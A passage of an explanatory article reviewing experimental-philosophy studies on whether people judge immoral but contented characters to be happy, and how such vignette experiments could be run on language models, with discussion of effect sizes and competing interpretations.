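# Giving experimental-philosophy studies of happiness to language models

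## What the human studies ask, and why give them to a language model

Experimental philosophy tests philosophers' empirical claims with scientific methods, most often questionnaires. Happiness is one of its topics. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether feeling good and liking your life is enough to be happy, or whether you must also live a good life. Part of that dispute is about what ordinary speakers mean by "happy". Since 2011, researchers have shown people short stories about contented characters, some decent and some wicked, and asked whether those characters are happy. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, learn from text that ordinary speakers wrote, so researchers could ask them about the same stories.

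One of the stories, from *True Happiness* (Phillips, De Freitas and colleagues, 2017), is about Sarah, a nurse at a children's hospital. She has the job she always wanted, feels good almost every day, seldom feels sad or lonely, and is highly satisfied when she thinks about her life. In one version, she feels this way because she helps the sick children by giving them vitamins that taste like gummy bears. In the other, she feels this way because she poisons them with vitamins that contain pesticide, and she likes to think about the dead children as she falls asleep. The sentences about her feelings are identical in both versions, and the question is whether she is happy in each.

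### Two conceptions of happiness

Someone who says yes without hesitation probably holds the descriptive conception of happiness, on which happiness consists only of psychological states, namely much pleasant feeling, little unpleasant feeling and satisfaction with one's life. Psychologists who study happiness use this definition, which lets them measure happiness without judging anyone's morals. Some of them think the ordinary English word "happy" has this meaning too. Phillips and colleagues cite the psychologist Daniel Gilbert, who finds nothing odd in calling a man happy after a day spent killing his parents. People who hold the descriptive conception disagree about which states count. *Not more than a feeling* (Reuter, Messerli and Barlassina, 2022) reports that speakers call a person happy if and only if the story has that person feeling good most of the time, which would mean that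 happiness doesn't require satisfaction with life. Sarah feels good and is satisfied with her life, so this disagreement doesn't affect her case.

The evaluative conception of happiness adds a condition: being happy also requires that one's life be good, in particular morally good. Philosophers usually trace this view to Aristotle. A modern proponent, Philippa Foot, held that a Nazi camp commandant who loves his work is not happy, whatever he feels. In *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, Kneer and Haybron (2023) point out that philosophers in this tradition usually claim that the wicked cannot be happy at all, so a finding that people think the wicked are slightly less happy would give them little support. Kneer and Haybron also note that much of the old argument was about well-being, or how well a life goes for the person who lives it, so a reader can think that the poisoner is happy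 and also that her life is going badly for her.

A reader with a descriptive conception of happiness should give the two Sarahs the same happiness rating, while a reader with an evaluative conception should rate the poisoner lower. The moral effect is the difference in happiness ratings between a morally good and a morally bad person whose described feelings are the same. Phillips and colleagues found this effect, but it does not by itself show that people hold the evaluative conception. A reader with a purely descriptive conception could produce the same gap by refusing to believe that a woman who murders children feels fine, or by being too disgusted to say anything nice about her.

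### How a vignette experiment works

Sarah's story is a vignette, a short story that participants read before answering a question about it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry *Experimental Philosophy* (Sytsma, Reuter and Willemsen, 2026) explains that such studies follow the logic of a drug trial. The researcher varies the independent variable (whether Sarah helps or poisons people) and records the dependent variable (the participant's answer). The researcher also randomly assigns each participant to one version of the story. Any group of participants includes people who adore nurses, people who give everyone high scores and people who barely read the story. Random assignment spreads them across both versions, so with enough participants, a clear difference between the groups' answers most likely comes from the difference between the stories.

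Writing two stories that differ in only one respect is hard. Sarah's pair nearly manages it, since only the last two sentences differ. The same experiment used a janitor, Tom, who either helps disabled students get to class or steals from students' lockers to buy alcohol. Tom's versions also differ in what he likes most about his job, which is seeing his wife in one and meeting young female students in the other. Either difference could help explain a low rating for the bad Tom.

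After reading, participants rated their agreement with the statement that Sarah is happy, from 1 ("completely disagree") to 7 ("completely agree"). They also marked three statements true or false: that she generally feels good, that she rarely has negative emotions, and that she is highly satisfied with the way she lives. In their main analysis, Phillips and colleagues included only participants who marked all three true, so everyone in it had said that the poisoner feels good.

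The experiment came in two forms. In the between-subjects design, each participant read one version and did not need to know that another existed. In the within-subjects design, each participant read both, in an order that varied from person to person, and could see exactly what changed. Participants could then decide that the change was irrelevant to happiness, so if their answers still differed between versions, the difference is hard to attribute to inattention. The drawback is that they might also guess what the researchers were testing. More people were excluded from the within-subjects form for wrong answers to the true-or-false questions (95 of 279, against 45 of 314), perhaps because they had to get six right instead of three.

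Both designs can be adapted for language models. A researcher can give one model the two versions in separate conversations, with no text carried over. This amounts to a between-subjects design, except that the same model answers both versions. For a within-subjects design, the researcher puts both versions in one conversation.

To compare gaps across studies, researchers often use Cohen's d, the difference between two means divided by their pooled standard deviation:

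d = (mean for the good version − mean for the bad version) / pooled standard deviation

In the between-subjects form, across Sarah, Tom and a third character, the good versions averaged 6.34 with a standard deviation of 1.09, and the bad versions averaged 5.44 with a standard deviation of 1.62. The standard deviation measures how far individual answers typically lie from their mean. If the groups were equal in size, the pooled standard deviation, which combines the figures for the two groups, would be the square root of (1.09² + 1.62²)/2, or about 1.38. Dividing the gap of 0.90 points between the averages by 1.38 gives about 0.65, close to the 0.66 that Phillips and colleagues report. The gap is therefore about two thirds of the typical spread among readers' answers.

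The within-subjects form has nearly the same gap (6.48 against 5.63) but a reported d of only 0.549. Much of the drop comes from the formula, which divides the gap by the standard deviation of the differences between each reader's two ratings. The pooled formula would give about 0.62. Comparing a model's d with a human one therefore requires checking which formula produced each.

With models, d can become enormous even when the gap is only half a point, because a model asked the same question a hundred times may give nearly the same number every time, which brings the standard deviation close to zero. In *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, Wu and Dreher (2026) had models judge a physician who either reports billing fraud or keeps quiet about it. In two of the four versions, Gemini-2.5-Pro's ratings of the physician's sense of duty did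 not vary at all. When ratings vary this little, it is safer to compare the raw gap in scale points.

### What a language model could learn about the word "happy"

A language model is a program that takes a stretch of text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or part of a word. Developers train it by having it predict an enormous amount of writing and adjusting its internal numbers to improve the predictions. This produces a base model. Given Sarah's story, a base model continues the text, perhaps with an answer to the question and perhaps with another story or a list of exam questions. To make it answer reliably, developers train it further on instructions or on people's preferences among answers. The result is a fine-tuned model, and the familiar chatbots are all fine-tuned models.

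Base and fine-tuned models each have advantages for the happiness vignettes. *Revealing Life Preferences Through LLMs* (Abdel Haq, Chandra and colleagues, 2026) used only fine-tuned models, because a base model may not choose consistently between two labelled options. But fine-tuning can also affect the answers. If a chatbot gives the poisoner a 2, the low number might reflect how people write about happiness, or it might reflect training that discourages saying anything kind about someone who murders children.

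A language model can be expected to reflect how people ordinarily use "happy", because predicting text well requires predicting where writers use the word and where they withhold it. Suppose novelists and forum posters tend to call a thriving villain "pleased with himself" and keep "happy" for decent people, or write that the swindler only thought he was happy. A good model would reproduce the pattern and give "happy" a lower probability after the pesticide case than after the gummy bear case. If writers don't make this distinction, the model can't learn it from their text. Abdel Haq and colleagues make a parallel argument about preferences, that literature, journalism, personal essays and online discussion contain many hints about which lives people find enviable and which they find pitiable.

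They also describe the opposing view, called "stochastic parrots", that a model reproduces the statistical regularities of text and encodes nothing about what people value. On this view, a model choosing between two life stories just picks the one that sounds more positive. The objection applies fairly well to Sarah. "Poisons", "pesticides" and "died" are grim words, which seldom appear near "happy", so a model could show a moral effect without having learned anything about whether wicked people can be happy.

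In *Value Entanglement*, Cho, Li and Leshinskaya (2026) found that morality can affect a language model's ratings of other things. They asked models to rate the grammar of sentences in which the number of errors was unrelated to the morality of the action described. Human ratings of grammar and morality were almost uncorrelated (r = 0.05). Qwen2.5 7B, a small model with openly available weights, gave −3.77 on a scale from −10 to 10 to a flawless sentence about abandoning one's children, and 9.29 to one about spending retirement savings on clean water for poor villages. Morality did not affect the commercial models' grammar ratings like this, but in some of them, such as GPT-5.4 nano, it did affect ratings of economic value. A model that gives a lower grammar rating to a sentence about a wicked act may well give a lower happiness rating to a wicked person too, and we would then learn little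 about happiness from the second rating. A happiness experiment on a model therefore needs a control question about something that morality should not affect.

### Defining happiness, calling someone happy, choosing a life

The question of what conception of happiness a model has learned can be about how the model defines happiness, whom it describes as happy, or what it would choose for someone. It is easy to mistake an answer to one of these questions for an answer to another.

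A language model asked to define happiness may give something close to a psychology textbook's definition, since it presumably learned from such textbooks. That would be poor evidence of how the model applies the word, because people's judgments can also differ from their definitions. Phillips and colleagues recruited 129 experts on happiness research, a field that defines happiness by feelings and satisfaction, and detected no difference between the experts' ratings and everyone else's.

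The vignettes test whom a model calls happy. A happiness attribution is a judgment that a described person is or is not happy, and the 1 to 7 scale records this judgment.

Choosing a life involves much more than judging how happy it is. Abdel Haq and colleagues showed pairs of life stories to GPT-5.4 and to about 2,900 Americans and asked which life they would prefer for themselves. The model's choice predicted a person's choice better than another person's choice did. But a person may prefer a life because it is longer, better paid or more useful, without thinking it happier. Few parents would choose the poisoner's life for a daughter, however happy they rated Sarah. The same problem arises with Robert Nozick's experience machine, an imagined device that gives its users any experiences they want while their real lives stop. Someone can refuse to plug in and still accept that they would be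 happy in the machine.

Predicting how satisfied people are with their own lives is also a different task, because the model estimates what people would report about themselves and doesn't have to judge whether a contented person should be called "happy". MIT Media Lab reports that models reproduce the broad global pattern of life satisfaction, but with deep structural biases.

No published experiment appears to have given Sarah's story, or the other happiness vignettes, to a language model, so there seems to be no direct evidence about whom models call happy. Researchers have given models the materials of other human experiments and compared the models' answers with the human ones, but those studies concern different judgments and bear on happiness only by analogy.

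A model can match people's answers to one question but differ from them on a related one. In the whistleblowing study, Wu and Dreher found that five models ranked the physician's moral character much as people did. But people rated the physician's desire to help others about the same whether the physician reported the fraud or stayed silent (a change of −0.01 on a six-point scale), while every model rated it higher when the physician reported the fraud, by between 0.65 and 3.52 points. Similarly, a model could match the human gap between the two Sarahs while treating the poisoner as secretly miserable. The gap would then reflect a judgment about her feelings and would not be evidence of an evaluative conception. Researchers should also give the model the three true-or-false statements about how Sarah feels, which would help detect this.

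## Judging whether an immoral person who feels good is happy

*The Ordinary Concept of Happiness (and Others Like It)* (Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe, 2011) reports what appears to be the first published experiment on the moral effect. It describes two possible lives for a woman named Maria. In one, she is caring and has a great family life, good friends and meaningful projects. In the other, she is vapid, has no real friends and wants only parties and social status. In both, she enjoys her days and feels there is nothing she would rather be doing. Participants rated from 1 to 7 whether Maria is happy, and they rated the caring Maria much higher.

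Other participants read about a Maria who feels terrible all the time and thinks her life is a failure, and they rated whether she is unhappy. Whether she was caring or vapid made no detectable difference to their ratings. This is odd if the low happiness ratings come from suspicions about Maria's feelings, because a reader who suspects that the party-goer feels worse than described should call her more unhappy as well as less happy. One could reply that someone who feels terrible all the time can hardly seem to feel worse. The design was also flawed because the people who rated happiness had read about a cheerful Maria and those who rated unhappiness about a miserable one, so the difference in results could come from her mood or from the word they were asked about.

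Phillips, Nyholm and Liao fixed this in *The Good in Happiness* (2014) with a character named Mark, who is dissatisfied and often distressed in every version. He either volunteers in clinics in rural Africa or hops from nightclub to nightclub across America. Ratings of his unhappiness were 4.96 for the volunteer and 5.00 for the clubber, and the scale left plenty of room for higher ratings. Ratings of his happiness were 2.68 for the volunteer and 1.63 for the clubber. The philosopher Stephen Stich pointed out that morality should then affect agreement with "Mark isn't happy" but not with "Mark is unhappy", which sounds absurd. The three researchers tested this prediction on 70 people, and the results matched it. Agreement that Mark isn't happy was about 5.3 for the volunteer and a little over 6.4 for the clubber, while agreement that he is unhappy was nearly the same for both.

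Those groups had fewer than twenty people each, and Mark's distress may be of a different kind in each story. In both, he lies awake with images of the day in his head and thinks that he could do more. That sounds like compassion when he has been volunteering at a clinic, but it is harder to interpret when he has been out dancing.

Phillips, Misenheimer and Knobe also compared love with lust. In their vignette, Susan has never been more attracted to anyone and can't imagine spending her life with another man. Her boyfriend is either kind, thoughtful and good-looking, or cruel, irresponsible, overweight and missing a few teeth. Participants agreed more that she loves the first boyfriend than the second, but their ratings of lust did not differ detectably. To compare "values" with "thinks is good", the researchers searched Google for sentences in which a writer uses one of these expressions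 to describe someone's opinion of a thing, and two raters judged whether the writer shared that opinion. The writer seemed to share it in 93% of the "values" passages and 40% of the "thinks is good" passages. The researchers concluded that some words for mental states refer only to the state, while "happy", "love" and "values" also involve a judgment about whether the state is a good one. They said they did not know why the words divide this way. Unlike the vignettes, the Google search used sentences that people had written for their own purposes, and language models learn from such sentences too. A similar count for "happy" would help show whether there is a pattern for a model to learn.

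The 2011 paper reports its averages only in a graph, but *True Happiness* (Phillips et al., 2017) gives its effect size as d = 1.603, which means the gap between the two Marias was about 1.6 times the typical spread of answers. Morality alone probably doesn't explain a gap that large. The vapid Maria has no real friends and nothing to care about, so someone with a purely descriptive conception of happiness could reasonably wonder how long her good mood will last.

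### Three explanations

*True Happiness* sets out three hypotheses for why a reader might give Sarah, the nurse who poisons children, a 4 for happiness.

The first explanation is bias. The reader has a descriptive concept of happiness but applies it badly, perhaps because of confusion, dislike of Sarah or a wish to believe in a just world, where people get what they deserve. The second is mediation through psychological states. The reader applies a descriptive concept correctly, but Sarah's crimes make it hard to believe that she feels as good as described. The third is that the reader has an evaluative concept of happiness. The reader accepts that Sarah feels wonderful but still thinks she isn't happy, because happiness requires more than feeling good.

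Phillips and colleagues think bias probably has some influence, and they accept earlier evidence that people connect morality with good feelings. They ask whether these two factors fully explain why morality affects judgments of happiness. They argue for the third hypothesis mostly by elimination, so their case depends on how well the experiments rule out the other two.

### Confusion, dislike and the just world

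Their first study tested whether the moral effect is a simple mistake. Its characters were Sarah, the janitor Tom, and Garrett, an uncle who either reads to his niece at bedtime or sexually abuses her. If people give the bad characters lower ratings out of confusion, the effect should shrink when they see both versions side by side, and it should be weaker in people who study happiness professionally. The researchers therefore recruited 294 people through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a website for paid online tasks, and 299 through academic mailing lists.

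Among participants who accepted the described feelings, the gap was similar whether they read one version (0.90 points) or both (0.85 points), and it did not differ detectably between experts and everyone else.

"Expert" is a loose label here, because the 129 people in that group qualified by their own answers to three questions, such as how familiar they were with happiness research. They averaged 13.56 on a scale that ran to 20. In *Is that all there is to happiness?*, a conference poster on the same recruits, Phillips, Mott and colleagues counted only 34 happiness experts. With that stricter count, the effect was d = 0.87 among experts, 0.52 among other researchers and 0.68 among everyone else. The estimate for experts is imprecise because there were only 34 of them, but there is no sign that expertise eliminates the effect.

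The participants who read both versions also explained why the difference between the versions did or didn't matter. In about 48% of the explanations, they said the two characters had different feelings, although the stories described those feelings in identical sentences. In about 22%, they said morality was directly relevant to happiness, and in about 14%, they essentially said they liked one character less. Taken at face value, this favours mediation over an evaluative concept by two to one. But Phillips, Nyholm and Liao had already warned that people have little insight into how they judge happiness, which is a fair reason to discount the 48% and the 22% alike.

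The second study tested for motivational bias. People may dislike granting a good thing to a bad person, and if so, they should mind less once they think happiness isn't so good. Participants watched a lecture, under three minutes long, about real research linking happiness either to creativity, generosity and health or to selfishness, discrimination and poor health. Then they read about Maria, who was either a devoted mother or a would-be celebrity who was no longer honest or nice to her old friends unless they knew someone famous.

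Agreement that happiness is a good thing averaged 6.69 after the favourable lecture and 5.23 after the unfavourable one, but the moral effect stayed about the same. Across both lectures, the mother averaged 6.27 and the celebrity-chaser 3.88 (d = 1.61). According to the poster, the effect was if anything a little larger after the unfavourable lecture (1.72 against 1.52). This counts against the idea that people deny that immoral people are happy because they see happiness as a reward. It doesn't quite rule that out, because an average of 5.23 out of 7 suggests that most participants still thought happiness was a good thing, and 117 participants are too few to detect a modest change in the effect.

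The third study tested a just-world explanation, that people rate immoral people as less happy because they want them to suffer. If so, they should rate the most immoral people as the least happy. One group of participants read about the celebrity-chasing Maria, and another read about a Maria who belongs to a white supremacist terrorist group and is plotting to blow up black churches. A separate group rated the terrorist's life as much worse morally. (The scale labels printed in the paper imply the reverse, which must be a mistake.) Yet participants rated the terrorist happier, at 5.74 against 5.23 for the celebrity-chaser.

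This result counts against the explanations based on dislike and belief in a just world, but it also challenges the other explanations. If happiness requires a morally good life, the terrorist should not be judged happier than someone who drops her old friends. Phillips and colleagues reply that the value in question need not be the avoidance of wrongdoing. It could be something like having a meaningful life, which a fanatic might seem to have more of. They also suggest, more simply, that readers may think the terrorist feels less remorse, which would explain the result without any evaluative concept.

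The celebrity-chaser's scores also point towards feelings. She averaged 3.88 in the lecture study and 5.23 in the terrorist study. Her story changed slightly (she now has three children), but the main change was in the description of her mood. In the lecture study she usually feels excited, enjoys whatever she is doing and feels great about her life. In the terrorist study she is in a great mood almost every day and very rarely feels sad or lonely. If that firmer wording explains most of the rise, many readers in the lecture study had doubted that she felt so good. This is only a hint, because the comparison is across two separate samples, one of which had just watched a lecture. But such doubt would also explain why the Maria experiments give effects more than twice as large as the first study, which excluded anyone who denied the good feelings.

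### Whether readers believe in the good feelings

Phillips, Nyholm and Liao ruled out differences between stories by using only one. It describes Bruce, a gay man from a religious home who has stopped going to church and started seeing a man he likes. He occasionally feels guilty but doesn't want to change anything. Seventy-one University of Michigan students read the story and rated Bruce's happiness, his distress and whether his lifestyle was immoral. Those who called it immoral rated his happiness 3.83 on average, and those who didn't rated it 5.02. The two groups' ratings of his distress did not differ detectably, and moral disapproval predicted lower happiness ratings even after the researchers accounted for perceived distress.

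This removes the problem of wording but creates another. Nobody can randomly assign students to disapprove of gay relationships, and students who do disapprove may also hold other beliefs about gay men, for example that they are lonely or will regret their choices. A question about distress might not detect those beliefs. The researchers had a vignette in which the morals did vary at random. A doctor named Richard works either for the Red Cross or in a Nazi death camp, and in both versions he finds the work upsetting but fulfilling. The Red Cross doctor averaged 4.63 and the Nazi doctor 3.54. But it is easy to imagine that the two men feel quite different things.

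The fourth study in *True Happiness* directly tested whether a character's morality affects happiness ratings by changing how good people think the character feels. In one experiment with 203 people, some rated whether the character "is happy" and others whether the character "feels good". Participants rated the morally good characters as happier than the bad ones (6.59 against 5.87) but as feeling about equally good (6.60 against 6.57), so a difference in perceived feelings can't explain the gap in happiness ratings.

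The question may have missed a difference in how participants thought the good and bad characters felt. The story states that the character is in a great mood almost every day, so a participant can answer "feels good" by repeating the text. A second experiment made this harder. The researchers blended photographs into a row of seven faces, from miserable to delighted, and participants picked the one that showed how the character felt. Half the stories now described bad moods, to check that the faces measured feelings, and they did. Across all the stories, happiness ratings averaged 4.11 for good characters and 3.29 for bad ones. The face ratings averaged 4.57 and 4.21, a difference that was not statistically significant.

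The poster reports what looks like the same experiment, with the same number of participants (403), and gives figures for the characters who feel good. For these characters, the moral effect was d = 0.97 on happiness and d = 0.36 on the faces, the second just short of the usual threshold for significance (p = 0.068). People may well have pictured the immoral characters as feeling slightly less good than the moral ones. That difference would leave most of the gap in happiness unexplained, but the data don't justify claiming "no effect on perceived feelings".

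The argument that happiness is an evaluative concept depends most on the fifth study. Some facts about a person affect happiness ratings only because they suggest how the person feels. For example, people who are told that a woman is very poor guess that she is unhappy. If they are also told that she feels great, they no longer need to guess, and the effect of poverty should disappear. Statisticians say that the information about feelings "screens off" the information about money. Stating the feelings should also screen off morality if morality affects ratings only in this way, but some of its effect should remain if being good is part of what "happy" means.

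Phillips and colleagues showed 400 people three characters each. For some participants the characters led morally good or bad lives. For others the lives were good or bad in ways that had nothing to do with morals: wealth or poverty, a comfortable or terrible job, an exciting or desolate place to live. Half the participants also read that the characters felt good and were satisfied with life. These were the average happiness ratings:

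| Difference between the lives | Feelings | Good life | Bad life | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moral | Not stated | 4.65 | 2.20 | 2.45 |
| Moral | Stated to be good | 6.29 | 4.93 | 1.36 |
| Non-moral | Not stated | 5.76 | 2.57 | 3.19 |
| Non-moral | Stated to be good | 6.49 | 6.20 | 0.29 |

Stating the feelings reduced the non-moral gap by about nine tenths and the moral gap by less than half. The remaining non-moral gap was not statistically significant (d = 0.32), while the remaining moral gap was large (d = 0.94). Phillips and colleagues take this as evidence that morality is itself a criterion for happiness.

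The inference works only if readers believe the statement about feelings equally in every story. Many people know somebody cheerful with little money and a bad job. A man who abuses his niece and almost never has a negative emotion is much harder to believe in. If readers fully believed that the first person feels good but only half believed it of the second, a purely descriptive concept of happiness would produce the same results. This study had no true-or-false questions to identify readers who doubted the statement. The first study did, and its gap was 0.90 points, compared with 1.36 in this one, although the two used somewhat different designs. Even those questions can miss some doubts, since a participant can mark "rarely experiences negative emotions" as true and still suspect that the rare ones are terrible. Kneer and Haybron have since challenged the conclusion, partly by reanalysing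 such data.

### What the moral ingredient could be

If the concept is evaluative, something about the person has to be good. Aristotle and Foot would say it is the life itself. Phillips, Nyholm and Liao tested this with four more versions of Sarah, which varied her intentions and the outcome of her actions. She tries either to help sick children with medicine or to poison them with pesticide. Ten years after her death, a medical discovery suggests that what she gave them had made some of them either less sick or more sick. Her average happiness rating was higher when she meant to help (6.67) than when she meant to kill (5.38). (The chapter's main text gives the second figure as 5.83, but 5.38, from a footnote, fits the reported statistics better.) The actual outcome made no detectable difference, with averages of 5.96 and 5.83.

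A separate group of participants took the outcome into account when they judged how good Sarah's life actually was. When she meant well, they rated her life 6.00 if the children got better and 4.57 if they got worse. People seemingly didn't take the outcome into account when they judged her happiness, but the timing may have contributed to this. The news comes ten years after Sarah died, and a reader may think that nothing discovered then could change how happy she was.

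The three researchers used this to build a theory that falls between the descriptive and the evaluative conceptions. It holds that a person is happy if she has good feelings and has no moral duty to avoid having them, given the life she believes she is living. Ordinary pleasures such as eating ice cream therefore count, even though no one is morally obliged to enjoy them. The poisoner's satisfaction doesn't count, because she ought not to feel satisfied with what she knows she is doing. The theory fits the case of the misled nurse well, but it has more trouble with the terrorist Maria, whose satisfaction seems at least as wrong as the celebrity-chaser's.

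*True Happiness* also suggests that happiness may be a dual character concept, one with two sets of criteria. "Scientist" is the standard example. People will say that a physics professor who runs experiments but doesn't care about the truth is a scientist in one sense, but that deep down she isn't a scientist at all. Happiness might likewise have a descriptive side (feeling good) and a deeper value. But the 2014 chapter cites an unpublished study by Chituc that tested for this and found that happiness had no more of a dual character than sadness or fear. The 2017 paper presents the idea only as a possibility for future research, and it would be wise to treat it as no more than that.

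The true-self account instead appeals to beliefs about a person's true self, the person someone is deep inside. *Beliefs About the True Self Explain Asymmetries Based on Moral Judgment* (Newman, De Freitas and Knobe, 2014) reused the materials of earlier experiments in which moral views affected judgments about happiness, values, weakness of will, praise and blame. It examined whether beliefs about the true self could explain all of these effects. People tend to think of the true self as morally good, according to *Consistent Belief in a Good True Self*. A reader might therefore decide that the Sarah in the poisoning story has a better true self that feels awful, even though she feels good on the surface.

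On this account, the moral effect is a kind of mediation after all, because it comes from a belief about feelings. The fourth study could easily miss this kind of mediation. A reader could truthfully agree that Sarah "feels good", pick a smiling face for her and still rate her happiness low, if they take "happy" to refer to deeper feelings than "feels good" does. The account might also explain the terrorist case. The celebrity-chaser is "no longer" honest or nice to her old friends, which hints at a better former self, whereas the terrorist has held her beliefs since she was very young. This explanation of the terrorist case is speculative, and a direct test would have to ask participants how each Maria feels deep down.

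### Children and Chinese speakers

If people learn from experience that wrongdoers tend to feel bad underneath, young children should not show the moral effect. Research on the "happy victimizer" gave good reason to expect this, because children under about seven say that a wrongdoer who gets what he wants just feels good, while older children and adults expect mixed feelings.

Yang, Knobe and Dunham, in *Happiness is From the Soul* (2021), told 60 children aged four to nine about two characters of the child's own gender who do what they like, get what they want and feel really good most of the time. One is always nice and shares toys, while the other is always mean, steals toys and hits people. The children rated each character's happiness from 1 to 4 with the help of pictures. On average, the youngest group, aged four to six, rated the nice character 3.73 and the mean one 2.03. Sixty adults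 gave average ratings of 3.62 and 2.13. The researchers had expected the gap to grow with age but detected no change.

They then tested a case in which the less moral character felt better. A nice child spends his time helping sick children in hospital and feels sad for them, while a mean child steals things and enjoys playing with them. The story states that the mean child has more good feelings, but only 25% of the child participants and 35% of the adults said the mean child was happier. When the two characters differed in walking speed instead of morals, 84% of the child participants and 83% of the adults chose the one with more good feelings.

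In a preregistered replication with 120 children and 120 adults, the thief was never caught, so participants could not assume that punishment had made him miserable. In this version, 23% of the children and 28% of the adults chose him as happier. Cleverness did not outweigh feelings in the same way. 73% of the children and 90% of the adults thought a slow learner with more good feelings was happier than a clever child who was bored. A child's morals also did not affect ratings of how fast he could run, so participants were not simply rating mean children lower on everything.

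These results are stronger than those from the adult vignettes. In the adult studies, participants usually still rated immoral people as fairly happy, with averages above the middle of the scale. Here, most people judged a sad, kind child to be happier than a cheerful thief, which would be very strange if their concept of happiness were purely descriptive.

The instructions given to participants weaken these findings. Some older children in the pilot asked whether they should say what the story said or what they thought. From then on, the researchers told participants that the questions were about what participants thought of the characters, and were not a test of memory for how the characters "think about themselves". This clarification is sensible, but a participant could also hear it as permission to overrule the character's own view of how he feels. In the first experiment, the researchers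 did not check whether children who had called the mean child not very happy still believed that he felt good.

Yang and colleagues argue that the effect appears too early to come from years of watching wrongdoers feel bad. This is evidence against the version of the true-self account in which people learn from such observation, but not against every version. Nichols, Strohminger and colleagues, who included all three researchers from the child study, predicted in their research plan *Authentic Happiness and the Moral True Self* that children first come to see the true self as moral and then connect happiness with morality. Four-year-olds might already have taken that first step, but the published experiments didn't test this.

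In the children's study, the researchers also asked 100 adults to explain to a child what happiness is. Most mentioned only feelings and other states of mind, and they very rarely mentioned being good. So adults seem to leave morality out when they define happiness, even though their judgments about who is happy depend heavily on it.

In the last experiment, 421 adults in China read translations of the stories. Mandarin has two common words for "happy". *Kuai le* can describe a feeling or a whole life, while *gao xing* describes only feelings, so people hardly ever speak of a *gao xing* life. Yang and colleagues predicted that morality would matter more for *kuai le*. Overall, the nice character averaged 3.47 out of 4 and the mean one 2.53, and the two words did not differ detectably. In their statistical model, the gap between the characters was roughly 1.1 points for *kuai le* and 0.8 for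 *gao xing*. This difference is in the predicted direction but within the range of chance.

Yang and colleagues take this to show that the moral effect doesn't depend on quirks of the English word "happy". But it can also support the opposite side. If the dictionary definition is right and *gao xing* refers only to how someone feels, then people who deny that the mean character is *gao xing* are denying that he feels good, even though he does in the story. At least some of the moral effect in Chinese must then come from doubts about his feelings.

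## The dispute over whether morality belongs to the concept of happiness

The main objection to an evaluative concept of happiness also rests on doubts about a wrongdoer's feelings, and it predates the first published experiment on Maria. According to the Brains Blog's *The Folk Concept of Happiness, Revisted* (2009), the philosopher Dan Haybron had told people about a man who believes that everything in his life is going well when it is really going catastrophically. They said that the man was happy but lacked well-being, and Haybron concluded that "happy" is primarily a psychological word. Gualtiero, a commenter on the blog, then gave an explanation of the early Maria results that fits this view. He argued that people get satisfaction from behaving ethically and bad feelings from behaving unethically, so readers use Maria's morals as a clue to how happy she is. Morality would then be evidence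 of happiness but not part of the concept.

Kneer and Haybron developed the objection in *Taking the Morality Out of Happiness*, which reanalyzes the 2017 data and reports a new experiment. The paper is a 2023 working draft that no journal appears to have published, so its new results deserve a little more caution than those in *True Happiness*.

### Counting people instead of averaging them

In the first study of *True Happiness*, even the immoral characters received an average rating of about 5.5 out of 7, so participants generally agreed that these characters were happy. That average could come from everyone lowering the immoral character's rating a little or from a few people lowering it a lot. The within-subjects form can distinguish these possibilities because each participant rated both characters.

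Kneer and Haybron found that 67% of participants who rated both the good and the bad character gave them exactly the same happiness rating. The share was about 80% for Sarah the nurse, 60% for Tom the janitor and 50% for Garrett the uncle. They describe the 67% as significantly above chance, but they tested it against 50%, and two random answers on a seven-point scale would match only one time in seven. Their test supports the claim that most participants ignored morality when they judged happiness. Kneer and Haybron conclude that calling the ordinary concept of happiness evaluative is an exaggeration when a third of people produce the whole effect.

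This third seems to have rated the two characters very differently. The average gap across all participants was 0.85 points. If the 67% refers to the 184 people in the main analysis, the others must have rated the characters about 2.6 points apart on average (0.85/0.33). With the good character rated near 6.5, the bad one would be near 4, where a participant no longer agrees that the person is happy. The averages therefore make the moral effect look more common than it is, and weaker than it is among the people who show it.

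Identical ratings are also limited as evidence. Participants rated their agreement that Sarah is happy, and the good characters averaged 6.48, close to the maximum of 7. Someone who gives both Sarahs a 7 doesn't believe that happiness requires goodness, but may still believe that goodness makes a happy person happier.

### Sick minds and alcohol

Participants who rated the two characters differently had to explain why, and Kneer and Haybron reread their explanations. Participants often described the uncle, Garrett, as having a disordered mind. "Garrett is a very sick person and can't really be happy," one wrote. An expert on happiness suspected that Garrett was battling inner demons and deceiving himself. Several participants mentioned the janitor's drinking. One compared him to drug addicts who say they are happy but realise after getting sober that they weren't.

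The janitor's crime is the least serious of the three, yet about 40% of participants distinguished between the two Toms and only about 20% between the two Sarahs. This is hard to explain if people lower their happiness ratings because of the wrongdoing itself, since murdering children is far worse than stealing from lockers. It makes sense if they are responding to familiar signs of an unhealthy mind, such as alcoholism. Acceptance of the described feelings varies in the same way. More than three quarters of participants marked all the statements about Sarah's feelings true, against about 60% for Tom and roughly half for Garrett.

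Kneer and Haybron are less consistent about Sarah. When they discuss the percentages, they suggest that most people rate her as happy as her kind counterpart because they see her as immoral but not sick. Later they say that the most likely explanation of the 2017 results is that people don't think well-adjusted, emotionally healthy adults poison young patients. Both claims could be true of different people, if the 80% accept that a poisoner can be healthy and the 20% don't, but the study included no question about her mental health.

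The objection has two versions. In the simpler one, readers don't believe the story's statement that Garrett rarely has negative emotions. In the other, they believe everything the story states but fill in what it leaves out. A person could have all the feelings described in the 2017 vignettes and still be badly troubled underneath. Kneer and Haybron cite earlier work by Haybron in which people seemed willing to call someone unhappy who mostly feels good and is satisfied with life but tends to break down in tears in quiet moments. Those people only need a broader idea of emotional health than the three statements cover, not a moral criterion for happiness.

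When critics present philosophers who side with Aristotle with a cheerful drug lord, these philosophers sometimes reply that the case isn't believable, because such a man would always be looking out for the police and his rivals. Kneer and Haybron point out that anyone who says this can't also cite the moral effect as support, because if people's reactions to supposedly cheerful criminals are untrustworthy, so are the reactions in these experiments.

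### Slaveholders and warriors

Kneer and Haybron looked for wrongdoing that a psychologically normal person could live with, so that participants would be less likely to suspect the wrongdoer of having a troubled mind. They chose cruelty to outsiders that the wrongdoer's community accepts. A man has little reason to feel guilty or to fear being caught if his family and neighbours approve of what he does and it fits his moral code.

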